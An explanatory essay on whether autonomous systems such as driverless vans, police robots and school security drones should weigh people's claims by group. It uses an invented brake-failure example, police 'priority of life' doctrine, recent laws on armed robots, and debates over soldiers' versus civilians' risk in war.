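# Impartiality and group-based priority rules in the ethics of autonomous systems

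## What a priority rule is and what impartiality requires

A group-based priority rule gives a person's claim more or less weight because of a group the person belongs to. Autonomous systems are machines that select and carry out physical actions without a person deciding each one, and one question in their ethics is whether to build such rules into them. A person's claim is a moral reason, strong or weak, against the machine harming them or putting them at risk. Driverless vehicles, police robots and armed drones can end up in an unavoidable harm scenario, where every available action puts at least one person at serious risk, so someone has to decide in advance what the software will do. It might protect bystanders before officers, or passengers before pedestrians. Or it might be impartial, giving no one's claim extra weight merely because of who they are.

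Better engineering makes these scenarios rarer but does not eliminate them. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that even in the most optimistic forecasts, driverless cars prevent only about 90% of traffic accidents. Their proposed car checks every possible action against three duties: to avoid endangering its passengers, to avoid endangering anyone else, and to obey the traffic rules. When every action would violate at least one duty, the car switches from its ordinary planner, which is built for performance and efficiency, to a separate procedure that weighs harm to people.

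Security robots raise the same problem. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) contains a checklist for buyers of such machines. One item is whether the robot will face decisions in which every option, including inaction, will probably cause some harm, and whether its built-in procedures for them are justified. The example given is a rescue robot that must choose which of two disaster areas to search first. A robot that simply stops is rated only amber, because both victims may then die.

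Some well-known police and military robots fall outside the definition of an autonomous system. In July 2016 the Dallas police used a robot carrying a pound of explosive against a sniper, which lowered the risk to officers, but Christen and colleagues class the robot as remotely operated. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun is closer to being autonomous because it can target and engage people on its own, though its designers require a human operator to consent first. The difference matters because someone programming an autonomous system has to write down a ranking of people or deliberately leave it out, whereas a remote operator can leave the ranking vague and unspoken.

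### Four grounds for sorting people

A priority rule can sort people by personal features, role, conduct or physical position. Personal features are traits such as age, sex, ethnicity or disability. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which Evans and colleagues quote, forbids distinctions based on such traits. Role is the capacity in which someone is present, such as police officer, soldier or passenger. A passenger might expect some favour from a car she owns or has hired, since it drives on her behalf. Conduct is what someone has done, such as committing an offence or crossing the road illegally. Position is where someone is, such as on the pavement, in the lane, inside the vehicle or in front of it.

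Everyday labels often mix these grounds. A jaywalker has broken a rule and is also standing in the roadway, so "jaywalkers last" could rest on blame or on position, and each ground needs its own argument. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version of the same theory, in which a car in trouble should not endanger road users who took no part in the interactions that caused the emergency. This principle also mixes the grounds, since it protects people partly for where they are and partly for what they have not done.

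Group membership can also matter only as evidence about risk, in which case the system is not applying a priority rule. Evans and colleagues use age as an example. Older people are more likely to be injured or killed in a collision, so a car that gives them more room may just be responding to the greater danger. Some societies also value the old more highly, and others the young. A car that copied those preferences would be giving people's claims more or less weight because of their age, apart from any difference in danger.

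### The police van example

In an invented case, a driverless police van's brakes fail. It can go straight on, swerve left or swerve right, and each option carries a different chance of death for an officer, a bystander and an offender.

| Option | Officer | Bystander | Offender | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 8% | 8% | 8% | 0.24 |
| Left | 2% | 15% | 3% | 0.20 |
| Right | 5% | 1% | 30% | 0.36 |

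Risk is generally the probability of a collision or injury multiplied by the severity of the harm. Here the harm is always death, so only the probabilities differ, and the last column adds them up. A real van would not have such exact numbers. Evans and colleagues concede that harm estimates will stay approximate, since a car cannot detect details such as the posture of another vehicle's occupants.

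A rule that minimises expected deaths selects left, where the expected number is 0.20. Under a strict ranking, a lower group's risk counts only when higher groups fare equally well. A strict ranking with officers at the top also selects left, because the officer's chance of death is 2% there and 8% or 5% otherwise. Since these three figures differ, the risks to the other two people don't count, and the rule would still select left if the bystander's risk there were 90%. Estimated risks will seldom be exactly equal, so in practice a strict ranking comes close to ignoring everyone below the top group.

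A weighted ranking is milder. It counts every group's risk but multiplies some groups' risk by a smaller number before adding up the total. Suppose the officer and the bystander keep full weight and the offender's risk counts for a fraction *w*. In percentage points, left then scores 17 + 3*w* and right scores 6 + 30*w*, and the lower score wins. The two are equal when *w* is 11/27, or about 0.41. Straight never wins, whatever the fraction. Seemingly minor changes to *w* can therefore have large effects. At half weight the van still goes left. At quarter weight it goes right, which raises the offender's chance of death from 3 to 30% and expected deaths from 0.20 to 0.36.

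The 2023 theory includes a weight of this kind, which Evans and colleagues call a valence and describe as "a weight added to the strength of each individual's claim". They suggest that it might track age groups, genders or types of road user. In their software, the weight multiplies the penalty for coming close to a person as well as the penalty for hitting them. The car therefore starts slowing down or keeping its distance sooner around someone whose claim outranks the passenger's. The ranking would shift small amounts of risk on every trip, not only in last-second choices.

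Designers can also combine a ranking with a limit. The "risk-averse altruist", a decision procedure described by Evans and colleagues, favours the road user with the highest valence so long as the risk to the passenger is not severe. Suppose the officer is the van's passenger and the bystander has the highest valence. If "severe" means anything above 6%, the van may go right, and the bystander's risk is 1%. If it means anything above 4%, the van must go left, and the bystander faces a 15% risk despite being the person the rule was meant to favour.

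### The swap test

Minimising expected deaths and putting officers first lead to the same swerve, but only the second rule depends on which people are officers. The swap test shows this difference by exchanging two people's group labels, leaving all risks unchanged, and checking whether the choice changes. If a rule ignores groups, the choice stays the same.

Ali, the officer, has an 8% chance of dying if the vehicle goes straight, 2% if it goes left and 5% if it goes right. For Bea, the bystander, the chances are 8%, 15% and 1%. If Bea is instead the officer and Ali the bystander, the expected deaths stay the same, so the rule that minimises them still selects left. The officers-first rule now selects right, where Bea's risk is lowest. Someone who had seen only the original swerve could not have told the two rules apart.

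A single failure of the test shows that labels affect a rule's choice, but a pass shows little until the rule has passed with many different sets of risks. If we exchange the labels of the officer and the offender in the original case, the officers-first rule uses the figures 8, 3 and 30% and selects left again. It passes because of these particular numbers, although it is as partial as before. Evans and colleagues illustrate why patterns matter with a coffee machine that decides whom to serve. It has no concept of age or sex, but observers discover that it gives coffee to young men and never to old women, a pattern they could not have found from a single cup.

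The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality fits the test well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) reports it, someone is impartial in a certain respect, with regard to a certain group, if which members of the group benefit or suffer does not influence what they do in that respect. On this account, to ask whether a rule is impartial, one must also say between whom and in what respect. The weighted rule that counts the offender at a quarter is impartial between officers and bystanders, since exchanging their labels has no effect, but not between bystanders and the offender, since exchanging those labels makes the van go left instead of right.

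A rule can pass the swap test and still be unfair. Evans and colleagues (2020) discuss an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Minimising harm means hitting the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This rule depends only on the risks and passes the swap test, but it disadvantages careful riders as a class and gives all riders a reason not to wear a helmet. Hitting the rider without one instead looks like punishing people for breaking the law.

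Failing the test does not prove a rule unjust either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, distinguishes equal treatment from treatment as an equal. A court that gave every accused person a year in prison, guilty or innocent, would treat them all equally but not as equals, because treating them as equals requires attention to their rights and to what they deserve. Defenders of ranking by conduct can apply this distinction to the offender in front of the van, arguing that his claim is weaker because of something he did, not merely because of who he is. Whether that defence works depends on moral argument about desert and responsibility.

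### Impartial decisions and impartial rules

A ranking might also be defensible if it resulted from an impartial choice of rules. The political philosopher Brian Barry developed this idea in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). First-order impartiality concerns particular decisions and means not acting on private considerations, and not doing for one person what one would not do for anyone else in a similar situation. Second-order impartiality concerns the rules themselves, which must be able to form the basis of free agreement among people who seek agreement on reasonable terms. Impartial rules can allow partiality in some settings and forbid it in others. *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere* (Sládeček 2016) gives the everyday example of a parent who may care for her own child above others but must set that preference aside when she judges a competition the child has entered.

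Barry's own example is closer to the van case. Elster (2009), in *Mimicking impartiality*, quotes his discussion of a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of them his wife. The man cannot say that he and every other rescuer should rescue his wife in particular. He can say "Everybody should rescue his wife", meaning each rescuer's own wife, because that rule privileges no particular woman. By the same reasoning, a city could not adopt the rule "protect Officer Ali", but this objection does not apply to "protect whichever officer is present", which names nobody.

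The parallel with Barry's rule is weaker than it looks, because his rule benefits anyone with a spouse at hand, while an officers-first rule benefits one occupation and places part of the burden on people outside it. Leaving out proper names is not enough to make a rule impartial either, since a rule that counted one race's welfare for less would also leave them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgement hold from every point of view. It notes that a racist who sincerely thinks his ranking of races is objectively correct can satisfy minimal versions of this requirement.

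Barry therefore requires more than generality. *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Cross, 2001) describes the test he adopted from T. M. Scanlon. People who know their own circumstances look for rules that others with the same aim could accept, and they may adopt only rules that no one could reasonably reject. Inequalities must be justifiable to those who get least, and the fact that other people are doing very well does not justify them. In the van case, the bystander must have a reason for her 15% risk that she could accept while knowing she is the bystander. A strict ranking makes that hard, because it would impose the same 15% risk on her even to spare an officer a tenth of a percentage point. Under a weighted ranking, her risk would at least outweigh the officer's when it is large enough.

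Critics doubt that the test yields definite answers. Cross reports Richard Arneson's complaint that the test amounts to telling people to follow the moral rules supported by the best moral reasons. Cross replies that Barry's premise of moral equality limits what counts as reasonable. That premise plausibly rules out a ranking by race, but it does not settle how to rank officers and bystanders, since both sides can give reasons that a fair-minded person would take seriously.

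"Impartial" can also describe how a rule is applied, whichever rule a city adopts. Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, distinguishes the impartial assessment of rules from their impartial application, and both from impartial benevolence as a direct guide to decisions. A van could apply an officers-first rule impartially by protecting every officer alike, or fail to apply an even-handed rule impartially, for example by shielding some bystanders less than others.

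### Equal risk beforehand and equal outcomes afterwards

Even people who agree to ignore groups can disagree about what to equalise. Going straight gives all three people the same 8% chance of death, and under some theories that equality would count in its favour even though going straight results in 0.04 more expected deaths than going left. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, also favours going straight. Evans and colleagues derive a similar ideal from the political philosopher John Rawls, which is that when a collision is inevitable, the car should spread expected harm equally over the road users involved. They estimate expected harm by multiplying each person's change of velocity in the crash by a constant for that person's vulnerability, then weighting the result by the probability of each possible crash.

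People who face equal risks can still have very unequal outcomes. If the three 8% chances are independent, there is about a 78% chance that everyone lives and about a 20% chance that exactly one person dies. Suppose instead that going straight would bring down a wall with an 8% chance of killing all three people and a 92% chance of missing everyone. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are unchanged, but the outcomes are now always equal. Few people would call that an improvement, which suggests that equal outcomes are not what people mainly want from a fair machine.

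Giving everyone an equal chance has more appeal. The philosopher John Taurek argued that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, so that each of the six has a 50% chance. But an equal chance can be the wrong response when someone already has a stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom already promised to one of them.

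Whether a choice treats people equally "beforehand" also depends on when their risks are assessed. At the moment the brakes fail, steering left is unequal, with a 15% risk of death for the bystander and 2% for the officer. It may look less unequal on the day a city chooses its software. The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging social systems as if one had the same probability of occupying any position in them. Someone with an equal chance of being each of the three people would face a 6.7% risk of death from left, 8% from straight and 12% from right, and would prefer left. That argument is persuasive for positions people fall into by chance, such as which pavement they are on when the van arrives. It is much less persuasive for occupations, because a resident who will never wear a uniform can tell, on the day the city adopts an officers-first rule, that the extra protection will always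 go to someone else.

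## Ranking by role in police work: hostages, bystanders, officers and suspects

US police trainers already teach a ranking by role, called the "priority of life" model. It puts hostages and other victims first, then bystanders, then police and other first responders, and finally suspects. In *The priority of life model*, Larry Witte, a deputy police chief in Colorado who leads his department's SWAT team, recommends this order for critical incidents such as hostage-takings and barricades.

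### Why hostages come first and suspects last

Mike Wood, a firearms instructor and retired US Air Force officer, makes the main argument for the order in Police1's *Why the LAPD hostage shooting is a failure of de-escalation policy*. A hostage has the least power to control or escape the danger, so her safety comes first. The man holding her can end the danger himself, so his safety comes last. Officers fall in between. Witte places them below bystanders because their training equips them to manage their own risk better than civilians can. Unlike bystanders, they have also accepted some danger by taking the job.

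The model avoids one objection to an officers-first rule, that it always gives the extra protection to the same occupation. Anyone might become a hostage or a bystander, and the officers who apply the model give up some of their own protection for these people. Suspects have more reason to complain. The reply is that they created the threat, but how far that weakens their claim to protection is a further question about responsibility.

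The model determines who should be exposed to danger when somebody has to be, and Witte adds separate limits on what officers may do. Suspects keep their legal rights even though they rank last. Force against them must be necessary, proportional and legally justified, and negotiation and less-lethal tactics are preferable. A robber who has put down his gun still ranks last, but under these limits officers may not shoot him to remove a remote chance that he has another.

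The sources are less clear about whether the ranking is strict or weighted. Witte writes that bystanders become the next priority "once hostages or victims are safe", which sounds strict. Wood writes of giving "added weight" to the hostage and says that the criminal's safety is also a priority, which sounds weighted. A programmer would have to settle this question, which officers can leave open.

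### The principle that every life is sacred

The Police Executive Research Forum's *Guiding Principles on Use of Force* (2016) takes a rival approach that starts without a ranking. The Forum, a research organisation of police chiefs, developed the principles over 18 months, after a series of controversial police actions that began in the summer of 2014. The first principle is that agencies should emphasise the sanctity of all human life in their policies and training, and it lists the public, officers and criminal suspects together.

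The Forum focused mainly on people without firearms and on people whose mental illness, disability or addiction makes them behave erratically or threateningly. It wanted police to drop the idea that they must resolve every situation as quickly as possible. These cases are a problem for the argument from control. A man holding a knife during a psychotic episode may not understand an order to surrender, so his supposed power to end the danger is a poor reason for ranking him last.

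Lexipol's *Priority of Life* (2016) replied to the Forum a few months later. Lexipol supplies policies to police departments, and the article's author, Mike Ranalli, is a lawyer and former police chief. He accepts that all life is sacred but says officers can't apply that statement alone in the field. When one person's actions force officers to prioritise, he writes, hostages, innocent people and officers typically come before someone engaged in "criminal or suicidal behavior". He adds that this ranking does not mean police value that person's life less, and that they should put nobody at risk, including that person, unless it is reasonable and necessary.

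On that reading, the two positions are compatible, because police can start from equal value and fall back on a ranking when they cannot protect everyone. But the phrase "or suicidal" is hard to defend. Someone who threatens only himself has endangered no hostage or bystander. If he is alone in a room, the only other people at risk are the officers who decide to go in, and they can usually wait outside.

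In Ranalli's version, the officers' rank also depends on whether they have "discretionary time", meaning time to consider alternatives. Officers who have it may be able to keep equal priority with innocent people, while officers who don't may have to accept more risk to protect those people. He adds that officers sometimes lose this time by rushing in, and then have to shoot to escape a danger they could have avoided.

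The Forum and Lexipol both argue that slowing down can also make officers safer. The evidence was limited, since the Forum relied on conferences, interviews, a survey of training and field visits, including to Scotland, where most officers carry no gun. The Forum also acknowledged that national figures on police use of force were unreliable. The FBI had been reporting about 428 justifiable killings by police a year, while *The Washington Post* counted 990 people whom police shot dead in 2015.

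Wood thinks de-escalation has already caused an innocent person's death. In June 2018, Los Angeles police went to a church where a man had stabbed a woman. He advanced on them with a large kitchen knife, using a folding chair as a shield, and ignored repeated orders to drop the weapon. Officers fired about four beanbag rounds, without effect. He then seized a woman nearby and held the knife to her throat. When he began what witnesses described as a sawing motion, three officers fired their handguns. They killed him and also hit the hostage twice, killing her.

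Wood argues that the ranking required officers to shoot the man early, while they had a clear shot. The delay did turn a bystander into a hostage, but the officers did not know it would when they reached for the beanbag guns, and a policy of shooting early would also kill some people who were about to give up. One case cannot show which policy leads to fewer deaths. The ranking doesn't determine which policy to choose either, because Witte starts from the same ranking and prefers negotiation.

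### Whether officers should come first because the rescue depends on them

Some would rank officers higher on practical grounds, because an officer who is killed cannot rescue anyone. Witte concedes that officer safety "might seem like it should come first" and calls officers' well-being essential to completing the mission. Lexipol warns that officers who take unnecessary risks may also endanger innocent people.

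Suppose a hostage will die unless one particular officer reaches her. If a plan has a 20% chance of killing the officer on the way, the hostage has at least a 20% chance of dying. A slower plan that cuts the officer's risk to 5% may be better for her, if the delay adds little danger. The officer's safety matters a great deal here, but the model already accounts for it by putting the hostage first and estimating her risk properly.

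The argument does not give officers priority simply for being officers. It applies only when someone needs rescuing and no second team is ready to step in. The officer in the police van is not on the way to save anyone, so the argument cannot justify steering left, which would reduce his risk to 2% but raise the bystander's to 15%.

### What changes when a machine replaces the officer

*Regulating Police Robots* (2023) points out that police robots vary in how much they can do without human intervention. Even a robot under constant human control changes the ranking, because it can face danger in an officer's place. The robot itself has no claim to protection, so losing it matters only because of the cost and because someone may be depending on it for rescue.

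An officer who shoots a suspect usually justifies it as defence of himself or of others. If the suspect can reach only a robot, the first justification largely disappears, along with much of the reason to hurry. The robot can watch a doorway for hours while negotiators talk, which creates what Ranalli calls discretionary time. The remaining justification is the danger to hostages and bystanders, so police who send a robot to a man alone in a locked house have a much weaker case for immediate force than police who send one to a gunman in a crowded corridor.

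Self-defence remains a partial justification, because officers may still have to make the arrest. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, relied on this point when he vetoed a bill against armed police robots in 2024. Putman reports in *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones* that Newsom wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to apply less-lethal force, either to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open or to protect officers from them. This is a reasonable argument for irritant gas but a weaker one for lethal force, since an officer behind cover can often wait.

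The Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, warns that police may be readier to use force against a figure on a computer screen than against a person in front of them. It also worries that weapons could misfire and injure innocent people, and that hackers could take control.

### The police van under the priority of life model

The van example has no hostage, so a strict version of the police model gives the bystander top priority. The van therefore goes right, where her chance of death is only 1%. The offender's chance is then 30%, and this option has the most expected deaths of the three.

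A weighted version could choose any of the van's options, depending on the weights. Every set of weights in this table ranks bystanders above officers and officers above offenders. As before, the van takes the option with the lowest score.

| Weights: bystander, officer, offender | Straight | Left | Right | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 21.6 | 19.2 | 29.5 | Left |
| 1, 0.5, 0.4 | 15.2 | 17.2 | 15.5 | Straight |
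| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 14 | 16.75 | 11 | Right |

A city that announced only the order "bystanders, officers, offenders" would thus have told its residents very little about what the van will do.

A more basic problem is that police rank a hostage-taker last because he created the danger and can stop it, and neither is true of the offender in front of the van. He didn't damage the brakes, surrendering won't help him, and he has no more control over the van than the bystander has. If control is what matters, the two belong in the same tier. Someone who still wants to send the van right needs a reason from outside the police model, such as blame for his earlier offence. The answer might change if he had cut the brake lines himself.

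Witte's limits on force don't fit the case well either. Officers may use force against a suspect to stop a threat, but this man poses none. A programmer who copied the four tiers into the van's software without the reasons for them would give "suspect" a meaning it doesn't have in police training.

### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a remotely operated robot, a wheeled bomb-squad machine to which they had added explosives. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, report that Dallas police were the first to kill a suspect with a robot. No software ranked anyone, since people decided to kill the gunman and controlled the robot.

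The priority of life model supports putting the gunman's safety below that of officers and the public. Whether it also supports killing him with a bomb depends on how much danger he still posed. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, says the killing took place during a mass shooting, while Har and Lauer call the situation a standoff with a sniper. Police were defending people if he could still fire at them, but if he was cornered and officers could stay under cover, the robot had made it easier to wait. Police in that position should also have to explain why a robot that can reach a suspect needs to carry explosives rather than a less-lethal weapon.

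Six years later, in late November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved the use of remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme situations. Before the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the proposal "spectacularly dangerous" and predicted mission creep, in which police start using equipment meant for extreme cases in everyday ones. The board reversed its decision about a week later, according to The Verge Today. EFF says San Francisco became the first city to change its policy to ban deadly force by police robots.

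Later events give some support to the mission-creep argument. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, write that the city's police began flying drones regularly two years ago and expanded their use faster than their written policy allowed. The department has now proposed a new policy. But EFF's complaint concerns surveillance, and a department that exceeds its rules on cameras will not necessarily do the same with weapons.

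### The school drones of 2026

The priority of life model most strongly supports using a fast armed machine in a school shooting, where there are many potential victims and no time to negotiate. Florida and Georgia are paying for trials of drones meant for this situation. News reports refer to the company behind the drones, based in Austin, Texas, as both Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense.

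Human pilots fly the drones remotely, so these are not autonomous systems either. WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reports that the control room is in Austin, more than 1,000 miles from the Florida schools. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, reports that the crew includes five pilots from competitive drone racing, emergency dispatchers and former SWAT officers. Teachers or administrators summon the drones with an emergency button or an app.

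Deltona High School, near Orlando, was the first to install the system. It has about 40 drones, kept in boxes of three in places such as the cafeteria, the gym and the auditorium. A company representative quoted by WTXL says the initial trial was never meant to cover the whole school. Two other Florida high schools are taking part. Georgia selected five schools, but one declined and the others were still deciding in May, according to The Current (2026). Georgia's trial is due to run until June 2027.

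The drones carry no firearms. In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025), the company's chief executive, Justin Marston, describes a fixed escalation. The pilots first sound a siren and order the attacker to drop the gun and lie down, then use pepper spray if he refuses. As a last step, they can fly the drone into him, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia high schools to test 'less-lethal' drones to confront active shooters*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) gives the ramming speed as 60 miles an hour. Marston told the newspaper that the drones wouldn't break up a fistfight but could respond if a student pulled a knife.

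This sequence resembles the police model fairly closely. The students' safety comes first, and the attacker still gets a chance to surrender before anyone uses force on him. That chance may take a few seconds, a real concession for a company that markets its speed. Marston says in News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026) that the company aims to launch within 5 seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and "degrade or incapacitate" him within 60.

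Marston argues for the drones on the grounds that most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes. Police usually take minutes to arrive. At Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 students and two teachers in 2022, officers then waited more than an hour to enter the classroom. A drone already in the corridor could start distracting the attacker while officers are still driving there. Deltona's school deputy, Trevor Autrey, told WTXL that the drones would also show him where the attacker was and distract the attacker during any confrontation. Blad reports that Marston compares the drones to sprinklers, which schools have in addition to fire drills and extinguishers.

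The urgency here comes from the danger to students, which taking officers out of the building does not reduce. The objection that a robot could simply wait has some force in a standoff but little here. The makers have to show that the drones would work.

The drones have been tested only in exercises, and no one has yet used them in an actual shooting. The most realistic exercise that reporters have described took place in January 2026 at Champion High School in Boerne, Texas, which was empty for the winter break. Police and other responders hunted a pretend gunman while drones searched room to room and carried medical supplies to actors playing the injured. By then or soon after, the company had given 25 demonstrations around the country, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos*.

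The planned evaluations won't fill that gap. The company says it is working with the University of Florida on an independent study of how much faster drones reach a shooter than officers do. Florida will review violent incidents and response times at the schools and ask people whether they feel safer. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a *Washington Post* count of 435 school shootings nationwide since 1999, so three schools will probably go through the trial without one. The drones must arrive quickly to save anyone, but a fast arrival doesn't show that pepper gel would stop a determined gunman.

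In June 2026, EFF objected that a drone using force in a chaotic corridor could hurt bystanders or people trying to help. It said there is no proof that the drone would distract a real attacker, and that online demonstrations mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins. The attacker might also shoot at the drone and hit students fleeing behind it, and EFF says it is unclear whether the pilots can see what is behind the drone. The Boerne drill partly answers the complaint about mannequins, but the other objections still stand.

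The danger from stray bullets is especially serious under the priority of life model because it falls on the people the model ranks highest. If drones drew more fire towards students than they prevented, a strict ranking would rule out using the drones, however well they protected officers. An armed officer in the corridor would also draw fire, so a useful trial would compare drones with armed officers.

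School safety consultants have raised practical doubts about the drones, which can't fly through closed doors, though they can break some windows. Michael Dorn, who testifies in trials over school shootings, told Blad that gunmen move quickly and that several teachers often press their alarms at once, making it hard to locate the attacker in time. Another consultant, Curtis Lavarello, worries that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the shooter. In 2022 the police equipment company Axon halted work on drones armed with tasers after members of its ethics board resigned en masse, partly over the risk to innocent students.

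### Laws on armed police robots and drones

By 2017 the US states of Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin had barred police from using armed drones, and Florida followed later that year, according to The Verge Today. A ban on drones does not necessarily cover a wheeled robot like the one in Dallas.

Later proposals tried to cover both kinds of machine, or at least robots on the ground. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended a New York City bill of March 2021 as a model. The bill would have banned the city's police from using armed robots or threatening to use them. It would also have banned any use of a robot that was substantially likely to kill, so police could not have avoided the ban by improvising a weapon.

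California came closest to a statewide rule. In 2024 its legislature passed a ban on weaponised robots and drones, with support from both parties and from robot manufacturers. Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) reports that the manufacturers were worried about people who post popular videos of home-made armed robots. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September because it made no adequate exception for police. According to *Calif. Governor Vetoes Bill Prohibiting Weaponizing Police Drones, Robots*, an ACLU lawyer answered that police are there to protect the public, "not wage war against them", and the bill's author said she would reintroduce it.

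Bills in other states have differed on whether to bind the police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York proposal aimed at civilians, a Massachusetts bill with an exception for police bomb squads, and a Montana bill that would have included local police. Bomb squads need robots that can set off charges, but the robot that killed the Dallas gunman was a bomb-squad robot, so a loosely worded exception could permit the use that prompted much of this debate.

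In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) wrote on 30 November that many lawmakers and residents were realising that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. That overlooks the state bans on armed drones, though it may well be true of places without one. EFF had said in June that a ban should cover both drones and robots, forbid pepper spray and deliberate collisions as well as deadly force, and stop cities from buying armed machines. Such a ban would also rule out the less-lethal robots that Newsom wanted to keep for barricaded suspects.

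Public money is going towards school drones. Florida approved another $564,500 for its programme in 2026. Blad reports that in May the US House appropriations committee said schools should be able to spend some federal safety grants on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems". Roebuck (2026) reports in *Could drones stop a school shooter?* that by October Deltona's drones, equipped with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, were ready for remote pilots to use. Those pilots work for a private company, so a law that binds only police departments might not apply to them.

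## Ranking by role in war: soldiers and civilians

Police trainers rank officers below bystanders in priority. This order is more contested for soldiers, especially when the civilians at risk live on the enemy's side. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, then commander of Israel's College of National Defense, argued that a state may sometimes put its own soldiers first. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers must accept risk to spare civilians on either side.

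### Kasher and Yadlin's order of duties

Kasher and Yadlin wrote for a state fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. Their doctrine puts the state's duties in this order:

1. Minimise harm to the lives of its own citizens who are not combatants.
2. Minimise harm to outsiders who have no part in terrorism and are under the state's effective control.
3. Minimise harm to its own soldiers in combat.
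4. Minimise harm to outsiders who have no part in terrorism and are not under its effective control.
5. Minimise harm to outsiders who are indirectly involved in terrorism.
6. Harm outsiders who are directly involved in terrorism only as required.

The ranking depends on nationality and on effective control, the legal test of whether an army occupies a territory. A foreigner in land the state occupies ranks above the state's own soldiers, but one outside its control ranks below them. The ranking also depends on conduct. Drivers, recruiters and planners count as directly involved, as bombers do. Someone who issues posters praising past bombers counts as indirectly involved and ranks below his neighbours, although a poster is a much more remote danger than a bomb.

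In Israel National News' *A View of International Law*, Kasher rejects what he describes as the usual ranking of duties, in which limiting soldiers' casualties comes last. A soldier is "a citizen in uniform", and in Israel he is often a conscript. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, argue that drafting a citizen doesn't end the state's duty to protect his life. The state must be able to give him a compelling justification for the risk of a mission, such as defending its citizens. Kasher and Yadlin think it has no such justification for risking his life to protect foreigners outside its control, once it has made effective efforts to limit the harm to them.

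In the police van example, the van's choice depends on whether the state controls the territory. Suppose the officer is a soldier, the other two people are civilians with no part in terrorism, and the van applies the list strictly. At home, the civilians come first. Their combined risk is 16 percentage points if the van goes straight, 18 if it goes left and 31 if it goes right, so the van goes straight. In foreign territory that the state does not control, the soldier comes first. The van then goes left, which cuts his risk from 8% to 2% and raises one civilian's from 8% to 15%.

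The full doctrine is less strict than this. It also requires armies to minimise harm to uninvolved people and weigh that harm against the military benefit of an attack. But a large enough benefit can make an immediate attack necessary even when the expected civilian harm is similarly high.

It is unclear how far the doctrine guided the Israeli army. Kasher and Yadlin, writing for the Israeli security research institute INSS, say the army had not officially adopted it, though three chiefs of staff had supported its principles. A critical essay, *The Most Moral Army in the World?*, treats the doctrine as the army's new ethical code.

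### Margalit and Walzer's kibbutz

Margalit and Walzer hold that the only relevant distinction is between combatants and non-combatants. They argue from variations on an invented battle, which Luban (2011) summarises in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, captures an Israeli kibbutz, and Israeli troops must retake it. In one version the civilians inside are Israelis. In others they are American Jews who came to support Israel, American Jews who came to protest against it, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has moved in as human shields. It seems wrong for the soldiers to take fewer risks for the American supporters than for the Israelis. If so, it is hard to say why the protesters' opinions or the villagers' nationality should make a difference.

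This is in effect a swap test, since it changes the labels while keeping the risks the same. Margalit and Walzer conclude that an army should fight near the other side's civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* quotes this guideline to criticise it.

Kasher and Yadlin answered in The New York Review of Books in June 2009 that the example did not address their position. They argued that a kibbutz in Israel is under Israel's effective control, so their doctrine already protects everyone in it. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army with effective control of a place would have no need to attack it. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer won this exchange. In 2016 Kasher and Yadlin explained that control means established authority plus the ability to impose it, even through battle.

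That explanation accounts for the kibbutz case but creates another problem. A Lebanese villager would rank below Israeli soldiers in her own village but above them once Hezbollah had driven her across the border. She is the same person and may face the same soldiers and danger, so it is hard to see why crossing the border should strengthen her claim against being killed.

### How much risk soldiers must take

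Both sides agree that armies must try to spare civilians and may have to accept some burden to do so. Kasher and Yadlin deny that this burden has to include danger to soldiers. They point to Israel's operation in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09, when the army dropped leaflets, made more than 150,000 warning phone calls and fired nonlethal warning shots. Margalit and Walzer answer that some people always stay behind because they are old or ill, are caring for someone who is, fear looters or have nowhere to go. US forces in Vietnam met this problem when they warned civilians to leave "free fire zones". An army therefore has to find out who is still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk.

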